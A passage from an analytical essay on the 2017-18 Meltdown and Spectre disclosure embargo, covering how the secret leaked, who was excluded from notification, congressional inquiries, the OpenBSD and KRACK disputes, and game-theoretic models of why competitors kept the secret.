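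The slip mattered so much because Linux developers had discussed page-table isolation in public for two months without mentioning speculation. They could not have done the same for Spectre. Separating the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs is a general precaution, and protecting KASLR was a published reason to take it. The Spectre fixes stop a processor from predicting where a program will jump, or from running ahead past a test. No lesser, published weakness called for such changes, and any honest description of them would have had to mention speculation. Cook told the panel that once anyone said "speculative execution", the secret was pretty much out. Developers therefore worked on the Spectre fixes in private, as they normally do with embargoed flaws. Corbet thought this left those patches in poor shape when the embargo broke.

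### From rumour to working attack

Over the following week the rumours spread from kernel developers to people who ran servers. Someone testing the PostgreSQL database with the new patch found it 17% slower at best and 23% at worst. On New Year's Day a programmer blogging as Python Sweetness wrote that an embargoed flaw affected apparently all current processors that use virtual memory, and that only new hardware would fully fix it. He had spotted similar changes in Windows and suspected that the attack affected Amazon's and Google's clouds.

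On 2 January, The Register published *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018). Its reporters reasoned that the changes to Linux and Windows were too large and too hurried to be fixing only a KASLR weakness. Citing Lendacky's email, they suggested that Intel chips might run instructions speculatively without checking permission first. They connected this to Fogh's July blog post, which described a failed attack but showed that speculative execution continued after a program broke the rule separating it from the kernel. They guessed that the Graz team had somehow proved him right.

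That was a good reconstruction of Meltdown. They also noticed that developers had removed explanatory comments from the public code, a sign to alert readers that there was something to hide, and that Microsoft planned maintenance on its Azure cloud for 10 January. They even identified the probable date, Microsoft's monthly update the following week. But they had not found Spectre. The article blamed a design error by Intel and mentioned Arm only in a postscript about its Linux patches.

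The next morning a researcher called "brainsmoke" posted a screenshot of a program reading kernel memory. He was a doctoral student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, according to The Register's update of 3 January, and had not agreed to any embargo. He had presented related work at a hacker congress in Leipzig two days after the AMD email. He added in another post that the crux seemed to be getting the right data into and out of the cache, a useful hint for anyone trying to copy him. By then The Register's reporters had seen another program that leaked a tiny amount of kernel memory, so brainsmoke may not have been the only outsider to succeed.

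Google then told the researchers that the embargo would end at 2 p.m. Pacific time that day. The Graz team was determined not to publish before Google or Intel, and had waited for this notice even after the screenshot spread.

The companies' coordination was already breaking down. Intel issued a statement at noon, two hours before the new deadline, and scheduled a conference call for two o'clock. Shortly before the call, AMD said in its own statement that its products were at little or no risk. A person familiar with the events told Bloomberg, in a report reprinted by the Taipei Times, that Intel had stopped consulting its partners in the final hours.

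Security firm Flashpoint later wrote that Google "broke the January 9 embargo". Google changed the date, but its own Project Zero team had set it, and a working attack was already public. Fortune (2018) reported that the companies disclosed early because news of the flaws had begun to trickle out. Waiting six more days would have kept the facts from customers and administrators, while capable attackers could have worked out the attack as brainsmoke had.

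### Should The Register have published?

Williams defended the article by saying that the secret was already out. He wanted to warn people to install the coming patches. He argued that anyone clever enough to exploit the bug "probably could have worked it out without us".

He was probably right about the most skilled readers. Brainsmoke already worked on this kind of problem, and the patch activity alone had alerted the Graz team. The reporters used only public sources, most of them in places where a serious attacker would look.

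The case against publication is that gathering the clues in one place could help attackers. Before 2 January an attacker had to notice the kernel patch, understand Lendacky's sentence and remember a blog post from July. Afterwards one article contained all three and explained how they were connected. Puranik of Atlantic.net told All About Circuits that many people were still testing their patches because they thought they had until 9 January. The article also drew general attention, and reporters flooded the researchers with questions, which made it harder to stay silent for another week.

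Williams's argument is weakest on the technical detail. He could have told readers that an important security update was coming and might slow their machines, without suggesting how the attack worked. Windows users could not yet install a fix in any case. But a vague warning would have added little to the rumours already circulating, and an administrator deciding whether to accept a 20% slowdown had good reason to want to know why. It is also unclear how much the article sped up the disclosure. According to The Verge, brainsmoke was guided by the rumours in general, and he found the attack less than a day after the article came out.

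### Defection, inference or rediscovery?

An embargo can fail because a member defects, by publishing early or by telling someone who will. It can also fail because outsiders infer the flaw from a public patch, or rediscover it from the product and published research. Contracts and penalties may deter defection, but they don't stop outsiders from finding the flaw themselves.

There is little evidence of defection. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the January panel, was surprised that the secret had lasted so long without even rumours. AMD's email came closest to a breach, but the sender was trying to exempt his company's chips from a patch. Someone may still have leaked the flaws quietly. Corbet mentioned rumours that the flaws had been for sale before January, but he offered no evidence, and a private sale would not explain why the news became public when it did.

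Other researchers also found the flaws independently, which might have ended the embargo much sooner. On cyber.wtf, Fogh recalls getting a Spectre-style attack to work during a conference talk in March 2017, more than two months before Horn's email, though only against code he had added to the target himself. Hansen counted four independent groups that reported Meltdown to Intel, and wondered how many others had found it and kept quiet. But the groups known to have finished the work reported it privately and then waited, so their discoveries did not make the secret public.

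The secret came out early because people inferred it from the fix. Corbet recognised a security deadline in the way developers were handling the patches, and The Register's reporters started from the same patches before turning to AMD's explanation. Brainsmoke's success was partly rediscovery, since he had the background to build the attack himself and had to do so. But he started after learning from rumours that there was something to find and roughly where it was. The Graz team had found the attack in much the same way a month earlier. Prescher's discovery at Cyberus is a clearer example of rediscovery, because he began with Fogh's post.

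A rough comparison with Spectre suggests that Meltdown's public fix helped outsiders work out the flaw. Spectre's fixes stayed private, and the day before the companies published, The Register's reporters had nothing on it, though they had worked out much about Meltdown. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Spectre was also harder to exploit and Kocher's group had found it without seeing any patch.

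Bruce Schneier, a security writer, argued in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* that repairing a processor flaw takes so many companies that keeping it secret in the meantime becomes much harder. Secrecy was harder still with Linux, because the developers had to publish the fix before they could ship it. AMD's email probably determined how soon the press understood what the patch was for. Without the email, the embargo might have lasted until 9 January, but the finished Meltdown patch had been public since 30 December, and the Graz researchers had started looking with much less information than that.

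## Did the embargo do more good than harm?

The embargo probably did more good than harm compared with publishing the flaws in July 2017, when hardly any defences existed. The extra months let the largest cloud companies protect the machines most at risk. Most of the harm arose because the chipmakers told so few organisations, and those organisations could say so little to one another. An embargo that included more organisations might have kept most of the benefit and done less harm.

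### What was ready on 3 January

Intel told the House that when the news leaked, "significant mitigations were already available and in place". That was largely true of the big clouds. Amazon said on 3 January that all but a small single-digit percentage of the virtual machines in its main rental service were already protected. Google said later that month that its cloud had been protected against all three variants since December. Microsoft seems to have been further behind. It still had Azure maintenance planned for 10 January, so some of its servers were probably exposed when the news broke.

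These companies had an interest in reassuring their customers, but Manion, who did not sell cloud services, also credited the major providers with protecting many users at once. He thought shared cloud hosts faced the greatest danger and doubted that the updates would do much for an individual user's security. If he was right, the embargo helped most where the risk was highest.

Linux was much less ready. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel that most Linux systems build on, listed the date of the first fix for each flaw in slides for an August 2018 talk. On Intel and AMD processors, the Meltdown fix reached the newest stable kernel on 2 January and two older ones on 5 January. The first fixes for Spectre variant 1 came on 17 January and those for variant 2 on 11 March, more than two months after publication. Arm machines got their first Meltdown fix on 17 February.

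The early end of the embargo explains only part of this. If it had lasted six more days, the late Meltdown fixes for older kernels would have been ready in time, but neither of the Spectre fixes would have been, unless the scramble after the leak is what delayed them. Kroah-Hartman's explanation is that the chipmakers told other companies but left out the kernel developers responsible for the affected code.

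Nobody knows how many attacks the embargo prevented. Intel said it had seen no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws before they became public. But Kim told the Senate that Arm had no way to detect such an attack, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred. Sri Sridharan, who directed the Florida Center for Cybersecurity, said at the same hearing that the flaws had existed for some 20 years and that adversaries could have used them throughout that time without leaving a trace (MeriTalk, 2018).

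Kim added that researchers had seen a rise in malicious code for such flaws only after their publication, which she took as support for having mitigations ready before disclosure. There is little later evidence. In 2021 the security researcher Julien Voisin found a working Spectre attack for Linux on a public malware-scanning site, though it seems to have come from a commercial testing toolkit rather than a break-in. This evidence fits equally well with the embargo having worked and with the flaws having been too awkward for most criminals to bother exploiting.

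### Who was left out

The main companies did not tell CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, about the flaws. According to Intel's letter, both learned of them from the public announcement on 3 January. Intel spoke to US-CERT that day and again two days later. It said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but the leak came first.

US-CERT therefore had to advise the public on flaws it had only just heard about. Its alert, *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (CISA, 2018), linked to advice from most of the large vendors on 4 January. It added links for the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora on 5 January, DragonflyBSD on 8 January and HP on 19 January. These dates are only a rough guide to when each vendor was ready, but HP's late date stands out because computer makers had to pass on Intel's microcode.

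The House committee wanted to know why the companies had also left out health care, manufacturing and energy firms, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). Intel replied that the risk to industrial control systems was probably low, because an attacker needs to run code on the machine and most of these systems do not run unfamiliar software. Intel gave the same reasons for leaving out the operators of these systems as for its other exclusions.

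This was reasonable for a controller in a power station, but it hardly answered the question about hospitals, whose staff use ordinary computers with web browsers. By late October the companies knew the attack worked in browsers. Intel's reply also concerned who could help write a fix, but many of the excluded organisations needed time to test and install one. Manion advised operators of safety-critical systems not to install the updates without significant testing, but such testing is hard when the patch arrives at the same time as news of the flaw.

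Kroah-Hartman told a conference in Vancouver that Intel had "siloed" SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, three Linux distributors, which package the kernel with other software, eWeek (2018) reported. Each knew about the flaws but could not discuss them with the others. Intel never told Oracle, which has its own version of Linux, and Debian, a free distribution, was not part of the process either. Kroah-Hartman said kernel developers "yelled" and pleaded until Intel let them talk to each other in the last week of December.

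These distributors normally share their work on security flaws, but this time each developed its own solution. According to Kroah-Hartman's notes, speed tests gave vastly different numbers on different distributions, and the Meltdown fixes for older kernels still had known holes. Some of this was unavoidable, because the older kernels differed so much that they needed a separate version of the fix. But the distributors could at least have compared their attempts, as Google and Microsoft had been doing since November.

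Microsoft seems to have understood the problem. In a letter to the House, quoted in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Laurie Tyzenhaus, CERT/CC, 2018), the company contrasted the usual hub-and-spoke arrangement with a "shared-bus" model, in which companies coordinate directly through calls, meetings and private mailing lists. Microsoft thought a case as complicated as Meltdown and Spectre could require the shared-bus model. The largest firms had something like this for the last two months of the embargo, while the Linux distributors had it for about a week.

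Debian's exclusion mattered because so many servers ran it or something similar. Kroah-Hartman said most of the world ran Debian or its own kernel, and so "was caught with their pants down". His main evidence was a report from one large cloud company that fewer than 10% of its Linux machines ran a distribution with commercial support. That company's customers are a good sample of the people most exposed to these attacks, though they can't represent the whole world. Intel was used to dealing with businesses, but those it dealt with in this case supplied only a small part of the Linux software in use.

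Smaller cloud hosts had to improvise. Katie McLaughlin of Divio described her company's response on the January panel covered by Edge. Divio disabled access to many of its systems and kept its customers' websites up in read-only mode. It also moved some services to Amazon regions that already had the fix. Three weeks later, its platform had still not fully recovered. Divio hosted nothing that lives depended on, and McLaughlin doubted that its approach would work for everyone. Providers with large teams could build their own kernels, but others had to wait for their distributor.

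### The patches that made things worse

Some of the first updates caused new problems. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reports that one round of firmware updates caused machines to reboot. According to Manion's testimony, a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting, Dell computers behaved unpredictably, and some Lenovo machines running SUSE's Linux could become unusable.

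The most serious error was in Microsoft's first Meltdown update for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008. It let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Meltdown itself only let an attacker read memory, so for a time a machine with the update was easier to attack than one without it.

Some antivirus programs also caused trouble because they relied on parts of Windows that Microsoft had changed. Microsoft had warned several antivirus makers some weeks before publication, according to Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*, but some of their products still stopped working. Manion noted that the changes also seriously affected whether customers using those products would receive later security updates.

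The lost six days may not fully explain these failures. Manion named a lack of lead time as a cause in some cases, but he also pointed to the complexity of the processors and operating systems involved. Microsoft had known about the flaws since the summer, so six more days might not have been enough to get the Windows 7 update right.

Secrecy was probably a larger factor, since it limits how many people can test a patch and on how many kinds of machine. Kroah-Hartman's account of Foreshadow, a related Intel flaw published in August 2018, supports this. Linux developers had proper advance notice that time, and their fixes came out a day after the embargo lifted. They still had to issue five updates in nine days, because the embargo had allowed little testing.

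Any embargo on flaws as deep as Spectre and Meltdown would have produced some bad patches. Publication in July 2017 would have allowed wider testing, but it would also have pushed companies to release fixes quickly, with attackers already at work, so rushed patches were likely either way. A middle course would have been to bring in more testers during the last weeks of secrecy, but the exclusion of Debian, Oracle and most small hosts made that harder.

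Manion also thought the surprise did harm. Many organisations spent considerable effort in January working out what the flaws were and whether they mattered, and he thought this took attention from security problems that may have been more urgent.

### Unequal treatment

Early notice was commercially valuable. A large cloud host could tell its customers on 3 January that they were safe, while a smaller competitor was just learning about the flaws from the news. Jessie Frazelle of Microsoft told the January panel that there was an "exclusive club" with unclear membership rules, and that small providers were outside it even though they bought plenty of Intel hardware. Corbet feared that only the largest hosts would receive such warnings. Benno Rice of FreeBSD thought community projects were even worse off because they lack direct relationships with chipmakers.

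Telling Amazon, Google and Microsoft first made sense because each could protect an enormous number of people. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to any company that runs several customers' programs on one machine. Intel could have told smaller hosts during the last few weeks of the embargo, once they had something to install, but it judged that the risk of a leak outweighed the benefit. The small hosts and their customers had no say in that decision and bore most of the harm.

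The complaint that drew the most political attention concerned China. In late January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned a small group of customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. According to a summary by Digital Trends, a Department of Homeland Security spokesperson said the department had learned of the flaws from the news. Rob Joyce, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said the National Security Agency had not known either. Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, later said that Huawei had also known before publication.

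Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government had known before the American one, because China monitors such communications closely. This is plausible, but he inferred it from how the Chinese state normally behaves, and nobody has produced evidence that Lenovo, Alibaba or Huawei passed anything on.

Intel also had practical reasons to tell Lenovo, which makes computers and had to distribute the microcode, and Alibaba, which runs one of the world's largest clouds. Even Thune conceded that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". Leaving these companies out would have exposed their customers, many of them outside China, and given their American competitors an advantage.

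Leaving out the US government is harder to defend. Manion reported that vendors worry about fairness, since a government can be both a customer and a regulator, and it is unclear which governments to tell first. A government might also use the information to attack others. These are reasons for caution, but the companies had already accepted a similar risk by telling customers in several countries. Manion knew of no leak caused by US-CERT or its sister teams. CERT/CC, which usually notifies more organisations than the chipmakers did, had seen only a few leaks in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Few of those cases were probably as valuable to an attacker as this one, so the record may understate the risk of a leak.

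Microsoft has a programme that gives qualifying governments notice of vulnerabilities five days before their planned publication. That would nearly have solved the problem, but it would have been too late because, as Manion pointed out, the vulnerabilities became public six days early.

An embargo also gives insiders information that could move share prices. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold shares worth about $39 million on 29 November 2017, the day Intel sent computer makers its confidential memo about the flaws. He kept 250,000 shares, the minimum Intel required him to hold. Intel said the sale had nothing to do with the flaws and followed a prearranged plan. Executives use such plans to show they are not trading on secrets, but Krzanich adopted his on 30 October, almost five months after Horn's email.

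No regulator is known to have charged him over the sale. He resigned in June 2018 over a past relationship with an employee that broke company rules. The timing of the sale doesn't prove that he acted on the secret, and the sale had no visible effect on how the embargo ran. But it made Intel's appeals to the public interest less persuasive, and a ban on share sales by executives who knew about the flaws would have avoided the suspicion.

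### What Congress found out

On 24 January 2018, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to ask seven companies who had proposed the embargo, whom the companies had told, and whether anyone had studied its effect on critical infrastructure. In their letter, quoted in The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*, they accepted that flaws like these involve "challenging trade-offs between disclosure and secrecy". But they argued that no company or sector could now protect people by working alone, and that this raised serious questions about embargoes in general.

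The committee published the replies on 22 February. According to SecurityWeek, all seven companies said they had followed standard industry practice, and none had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before the flaws became public. Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*, citing Reuters, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it had left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments. So the team that had set the deadline did not regard warning governments as its job, and the chipmakers delayed doing so until the end of the embargo.

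The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July. Intel declined to attend, although Thune thought it "should have been here", and Arm was the only chip company to testify. Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable", but accepted that the companies seemed to have patched the flaws reasonably well. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report vulnerabilities promptly. She also asked how many government computers were still unprotected six months after publication.

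Thune told the hearing that only one company, IBM, had reported contacting the US government before 3 January. He was summarising answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, which had written in February to the seven companies the House contacted, and also to IBM, Cisco, Nvidia, Lenovo and Huawei. His statement seems to contradict the letters to the House because the House had not written to IBM.

IBM's actions are less clear. On 17 July Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, wrote to CERT/CC about the affair. *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (Lynch, 2018) reports that, according to their letter, one company had informed "CERT" about a month before the flaws became public. That company was presumably IBM, but "CERT" was probably not CERT/CC, since Thune had just said that no vendor had involved CERT/CC, and Manion had said the same. IBM more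 likely told some part of the federal government in early December. If that was Homeland Security, the message did not reach whoever later spoke for the department.

Kim wrote in her testimony that Arm did not contact the government before the first flaws came out in January, but did give it advance notice of the fourth variant, published that May. MeriTalk reported that she told the hearing Arm had notified the government before publication. MeriTalk probably confused the two disclosures.

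In their July letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and Walden were most concerned about companies that had to test patches extensively before using them. They wrote that poor coordination and late notice could significantly increase the risk to these companies. They wanted a better-run process and did not call for an end to embargoes.

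### Would disclosure in July 2017 have been better?

Four people who knew the case well reached different verdicts. Manion gave his to the Senate, and Kroah-Hartman gave his mostly in Vancouver. Cook and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, spoke on the January panel.

| Who | Verdict | What he would have preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Manion | "Reasonably successful", but too concerned with preventing leaks | An embargo that included more vendors and warned governments |
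| Cook | The secrecy worked fairly well, but the notification did not | The same secrecy, with better choices about whom to tell |
| Kroah-Hartman | "Intel really messed up on this" | Early notice to kernel developers, who could then work with all the distributors |
| Huang | The secrecy was itself a mistake | Open work on the fixes by the whole community |

Only Huang rejected the embargo outright, and the audience applauded him. He argued that state-level attackers monitor the channels the companies used, and so probably learned of the flaws when the companies did. If so, the embargo kept the flaws secret from people who might have helped, but not from the most dangerous attackers.

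If Huang was right about the spies, the embargo gave little protection against the best-equipped governments. But it would still have protected people from criminals and less capable states, which would have learned of the flaws from publication without having to find them. They would also have caught up quickly. In January 2018 brainsmoke got Meltdown working with little more than rumours to go on.

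The defences would have taken much longer. Meltdown supports openness more strongly, because KAISER was already public. Linux developers needed about two months to get it into the kernel once they took it up seriously. If they had started in July, they might have finished by the autumn, well before they did.

Kroah-Hartman made a version of this argument on a security mailing list in January 2018. He was replying to Igor Seletskiy, who ran CloudLinux, a company that sells a version of Linux to hosting companies. In *How to deal with reporters who don't want their bugs fixed?*, Seletskiy (2018) had complained that the "semi-public" handling of Meltdown was dreadful and said he would prefer full secrecy. Kroah-Hartman replied that the handling had in fact been "private and siloed", and that a semi-public process would have fixed Meltdown sooner.

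Both had a point. Seletskiy was right that working on a patch in public under a cover story started the rumours that ended the embargo. But the secrecy also kept away developers who could have finished the patch earlier. Disclosing the flaws openly would have brought the Linux fix forward by perhaps three months, but attackers would have had the details for at least two months before it arrived. Windows and Apple users would have depended on Microsoft and Apple for fixes, because outsiders could do little to repair those closed systems.

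The case for early publication is weaker for Spectre. In July 2017 neither retpoline nor the new microcode was ready, and volunteers could not have helped with the microcode. Openness might have improved the Linux patches, which Corbet found in poor shape when they emerged. But even after months of private work, the first stable fixes for variant 2 took until March. Cook asked the panel what would have happened if the secret had come out in July, and thought any fixes would have taken months. He works for Google, which gained from the embargo, but the dates support his estimate.

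Cloud customers would have suffered most from disclosure in July. Divio could put its customers' sites into read-only mode because fixes were already arriving. In July, it would have had to keep them read-only for months or run with a known vulnerability. The large hosts would have faced the same choice for millions of customers. They could have given some customers separate physical machines, but probably nowhere near as many as needed.

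Kroah-Hartman's criticism does not really favour July publication, because the normal procedure he wanted Intel to use from the start is also private. As he described it in Vancouver, the kernel's security team brings in the right developers, works with the distributors and then releases the patches. He also said that Intel had improved by August 2018, and that the crisis had given Windows and Linux developers a new private channel through which they fix bugs for each other.

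Manion's verdict is the most balanced, though his own organisation was among those the chipmakers had left out. He held that an embargo with more participants needs to be shorter, and he thought a long one was unlikely to hold in a case of this size. The difficulty with his proposal is that, according to Google's Paul Turner, even 90 days would not have been enough to deploy the mitigations. Telling everyone in June would have risked a leak throughout the period when there was no defence.

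The chipmakers could have told more people in stages. A leak in July would have been disastrous. By December, most of the big clouds were protected and the Meltdown patch was nearly finished, so a leak was survivable, as the events of January showed. Telling others had also become more useful, because there were now patches for Debian to package, hospitals to test and small hosts to install. By November, telling many more people would probably have done more good than harm, yet Intel kept the Linux distributors apart from one another for another month or more and put off briefing governments until it was too late.

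## Why did competitors keep the secret, and how long could they have kept it?

The companies kept the secret mainly because almost any of them that disclosed it would have endangered its own customers. That made this embargo easier to keep than agreements in which each member gains by cheating. But the chance of a leak rises with every organisation that knows and every month that passes. Under rough assumptions, three companies could probably have kept the secret for seven months, but fifty probably could not have.

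### What each company stood to lose

For most of 2017, early publication would have helped attackers more than anyone else. All the main companies had customers whose machines were vulnerable to Spectre, so a company that published early would have exposed its own customers. It would also have angered engineers whose help it still needed. Even a company that finished its own work first wouldn't have been safe, because its fixes often depended on another firm's.

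This reason for silence weakened as companies finished their fixes. Google had protected its cloud by December, so publication would have done its cloud business little harm and might have won it customers. It still had reasons to wait, because Chrome's protections were not due until late January and its cloud customers had their own systems to patch. The agreed date also made the secret easier to keep, since a company with its fix ready had only a few weeks to wait. Project Zero controlled the deadline, so a slow rival could not delay publication indefinitely.

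AMD had the least to lose from news of Meltdown, which it believed did not affect its chips. If the embargo had covered Meltdown alone, AMD could have published and embarrassed Intel without endangering its own customers. But the embargo also covered Spectre, which did affect AMD's chips, and anyone who learned that speculative execution leaked secrets in one way would soon have looked for others. Handling the two flaws together therefore gave AMD a reason to keep Intel's secret, though it did not prevent AMD's revealing email of 26 December.

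### OpenBSD and the penalty for patching early

An organisation that breaks an embargo may hear about the next flaw later than everyone else. This happened to OpenBSD, a free operating system, after the discovery of KRACK, a set of weaknesses in the WPA2 protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks. Vanhoef, who found the weaknesses, gives his account in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. An attacker within radio range replays part of the exchange that sets up a connection, which makes the victim's device reinstall an encryption key it is already using and reset a counter whose values should never repeat with the same key. The attacker can then decrypt some of the traffic.

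Vanhoef, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, told OpenBSD about the flaws on 15 July 2017 and suggested a fix. He planned to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, replied that holding back a finished fix for a month was "very discouraging" for open-source developers. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release the fix without explaining it. He then realised that the problem lay in the Wi-Fi standard itself and affected far more products than he had tested. He brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. The flaws did not become public until 16 October.

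Vanhoef later regretted the compromise because others might have rediscovered the flaw by studying OpenBSD's patch. He announced that OpenBSD would in future hear about vulnerabilities closer to the end of an embargo.

OpenBSD has a good defence. It had the finder's permission to patch, and Fichtner (2017), in the mailing-list post *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, points out that the patch came out on 30 August, the date Vanhoef had first meant to publish. The patch was early only because the embargo had been extended by about six weeks. Edge (2017), in *KRACK, ROCA, and device insecurity*, called de Raadt's complaint "quite reasonable" and noted that the penalty might soon matter, since Vanhoef was hinting that he would find more Wi-Fi flaws.

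OpenBSD's conduct a few months earlier is harder to defend. The security firm Qualys had found the Stack Clash, a group of memory flaws in several operating systems. According to Qualys (2017), OpenBSD agreed on 12 May to keep quiet until 30 May, but by 19 May it had publicly patched two of the affected pieces of code. Qualys asked why, and OpenBSD replied without explaining. On 21 June Qualys asked on a public mailing list whether OpenBSD would respect the next embargo. Less than a month later, Vanhoef still included OpenBSD in his first round of notices. The penalty is informal and depends on each finder knowing and caring about what happened to the last one.

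Some OpenBSD developers object to embargoes in principle. In his May 2016 blog post *regarding embargoes*, Unangst argued that people should count the whole time from the discovery of a flaw until users have the patch, and that coordination makes this longer. He also complained that a large company can advertise its early access to attract customers, which then justifies giving it more early access. He believed, without figures, that attackers mostly exploit machines left unpatched for a week or more. Even so, he thought OpenBSD should not disclose other people's bugs, and he wrote the post to apologise for accidentally doing so the day before.

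The KRACK affair may have affected who heard about Spectre. Manion suggested that coordinators might have held back notice of Meltdown and Spectre from some vendors, and he pointed to KRACK as an earlier example. This would help explain why the BSD projects heard only at Christmas, but it can't be the whole explanation, because FreeBSD heard late too and the complaints from Vanhoef and Qualys concerned only OpenBSD.

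Late notice penalises a project by leaving its users, who did nothing wrong, unprotected on publication day. It works only against organisations whose help the others don't need. Nobody could have punished Intel or AMD by hiding the next processor flaw from them, because only they could write the microcode to fix it. The chipmakers must therefore have stayed silent mostly because of what they would lose immediately by talking.

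### Was it a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt, where two hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who doubts his partner will settle for the hare.

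The table gives illustrative payoffs to one of two firms that share an embargoed flaw, at a time when neither has finished its fix.

| | The other firm waits | The other firm publishes early |
|---|---|---|
| This firm waits | 4 | 0 |
| This firm publishes early | 2 | 1 |

A firm that publishes alone gains some credit for candour and can advise its customers first, but it also puts those customers at risk, so it scores 2. A firm that waits while the other publishes scores 0, because its customers learn of the danger from a competitor. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, in which each firm does best by waiting if the other waits and publishing if the other publishes. If publishing alone scored 5 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

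For most of the embargo, the payoff for exposing the flaws alone was probably closer to 2 than to 5 for any firm whose own products were vulnerable. Custom among security teams also kept this payoff low. SearchSecurity reported that Google's Matt Linton told the Black Hat audience that "nobody throws shade" after a joint disclosure, so a firm wasn't supposed to use the affair to advertise against its partners. AMD's payoff for exposing Meltdown alone might have been a 5. Google's probably rose during December as its own protections went into service.

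A stag hunt still requires trust, and more of it as the number of hunters grows. With the payoffs above, a firm should wait if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait. If there are ten firms and any one of them can spoil the secret, that one-third threshold applies to the chance that all nine others wait, so a firm needs to be about 89% sure of each. With fifty firms, it needs to be about 98% sure of each. A firm may therefore publish first even if it would rather keep the secret, because it expects another firm to publish.

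*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, a 2020 paper by Adam Hastings and Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University, takes a gloomier view of chipmakers' incentives. They argue that chipmakers face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to build in protection at all. Customers can easily see that one processor is faster than another but can't judge which is safer. A chipmaker that accepts a slowdown for security loses sales to one that doesn't, so none of them accepts it. For this reason, they expected Spectre to remain unresolved.

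They treat Meltdown as an exception. It affected Intel but not AMD, Intel's main competitor in PCs and servers, and customers learned this from the publicity. Intel therefore had a strong commercial reason to repair its designs, and in late 2018 it announced processors with fixes built into the hardware.

Their second argument is that a chipmaker gains from delaying disclosure, because it can go on selling the product to people who don't know about the flaw. They propose that an industry body with power over its members mediate disclosure. Their model is JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips and includes large buyers as well as manufacturers. JEDEC twice got its members to agree on defences against Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory cells. The first attempt, in 2014, left many chips vulnerable.

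The dilemma over building in protection does not describe the embargo well. The chipmakers all prepared microcode that would slow their products, and Google taught its competitors a faster defence than the one they might otherwise have used. This was probably because the flaws were going to become public on a known date, after which customers could ask which products had protection. The dilemma depends on customers being unable to ask this. Hastings and Sethumadhavan could fairly reply that their argument concerns permanent repairs to the hardware, and that the 2018 patches put the burden on users.

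The argument about delay fits the case better. The companies probably needed more than 90 days for the engineering, but a company that only wanted to keep selling flawed chips would have asked for the same extension. No chipmaker had to stop selling anything during those months, so the embargo is weak evidence that competitors can jointly give up something profitable, as AI developers might have to do if they withheld a capability.

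### The unilateralist's curse

Even a group whose members all want to do the right thing may fail to keep a secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all care only about the common good, and each estimates how much good the action would do on balance. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If each person acts on their own estimate, the person with the highest one decides for everybody, and the larger the group, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

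If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose ten companies share a secret and each has a 5% chance of deciding that the public ought to know. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

One company can account for most of the risk. Suppose that nine of the ten companies each have a 2% chance of publishing and the tenth has a 32% chance. The average is still 5%, and the risk for the group is about 43%. If the coordinator leaves out the tenth company, the risk falls to about 17%. Vanhoef made at least a rough calculation of this kind when he decided to tell OpenBSD later.

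A post on the forum LessWrong, *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, points out that the result depends on people acting naively on their first impressions. A more careful person would notice that her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and that the others' silence suggests they all judged publication harmful. She should then doubt her own judgement. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent regardless, their silence reveals nothing, and she no longer has that reason to doubt herself. The solution is for each person who favours publication to publish only some of the time.

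In the post's example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. If they simply acted on their own impressions, they would publish a harmful discovery about 99% of the time, because at least one of them would almost always misjudge it. If they reason more carefully and follow the equilibrium the post describes, anyone who favours publication does so with a probability of about 15%. By the same formula, the group then publishes a harmful discovery about 43% of the time and fails to publish a beneficial one about 18% of the time. If they consulted each other and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

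Bostrom and colleagues also recommend voting where people can communicate. Where they can't, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, although the group would then have to accept that person's mistakes. The companies in the Spectre embargo similarly accepted that Project Zero would set the disclosure date.

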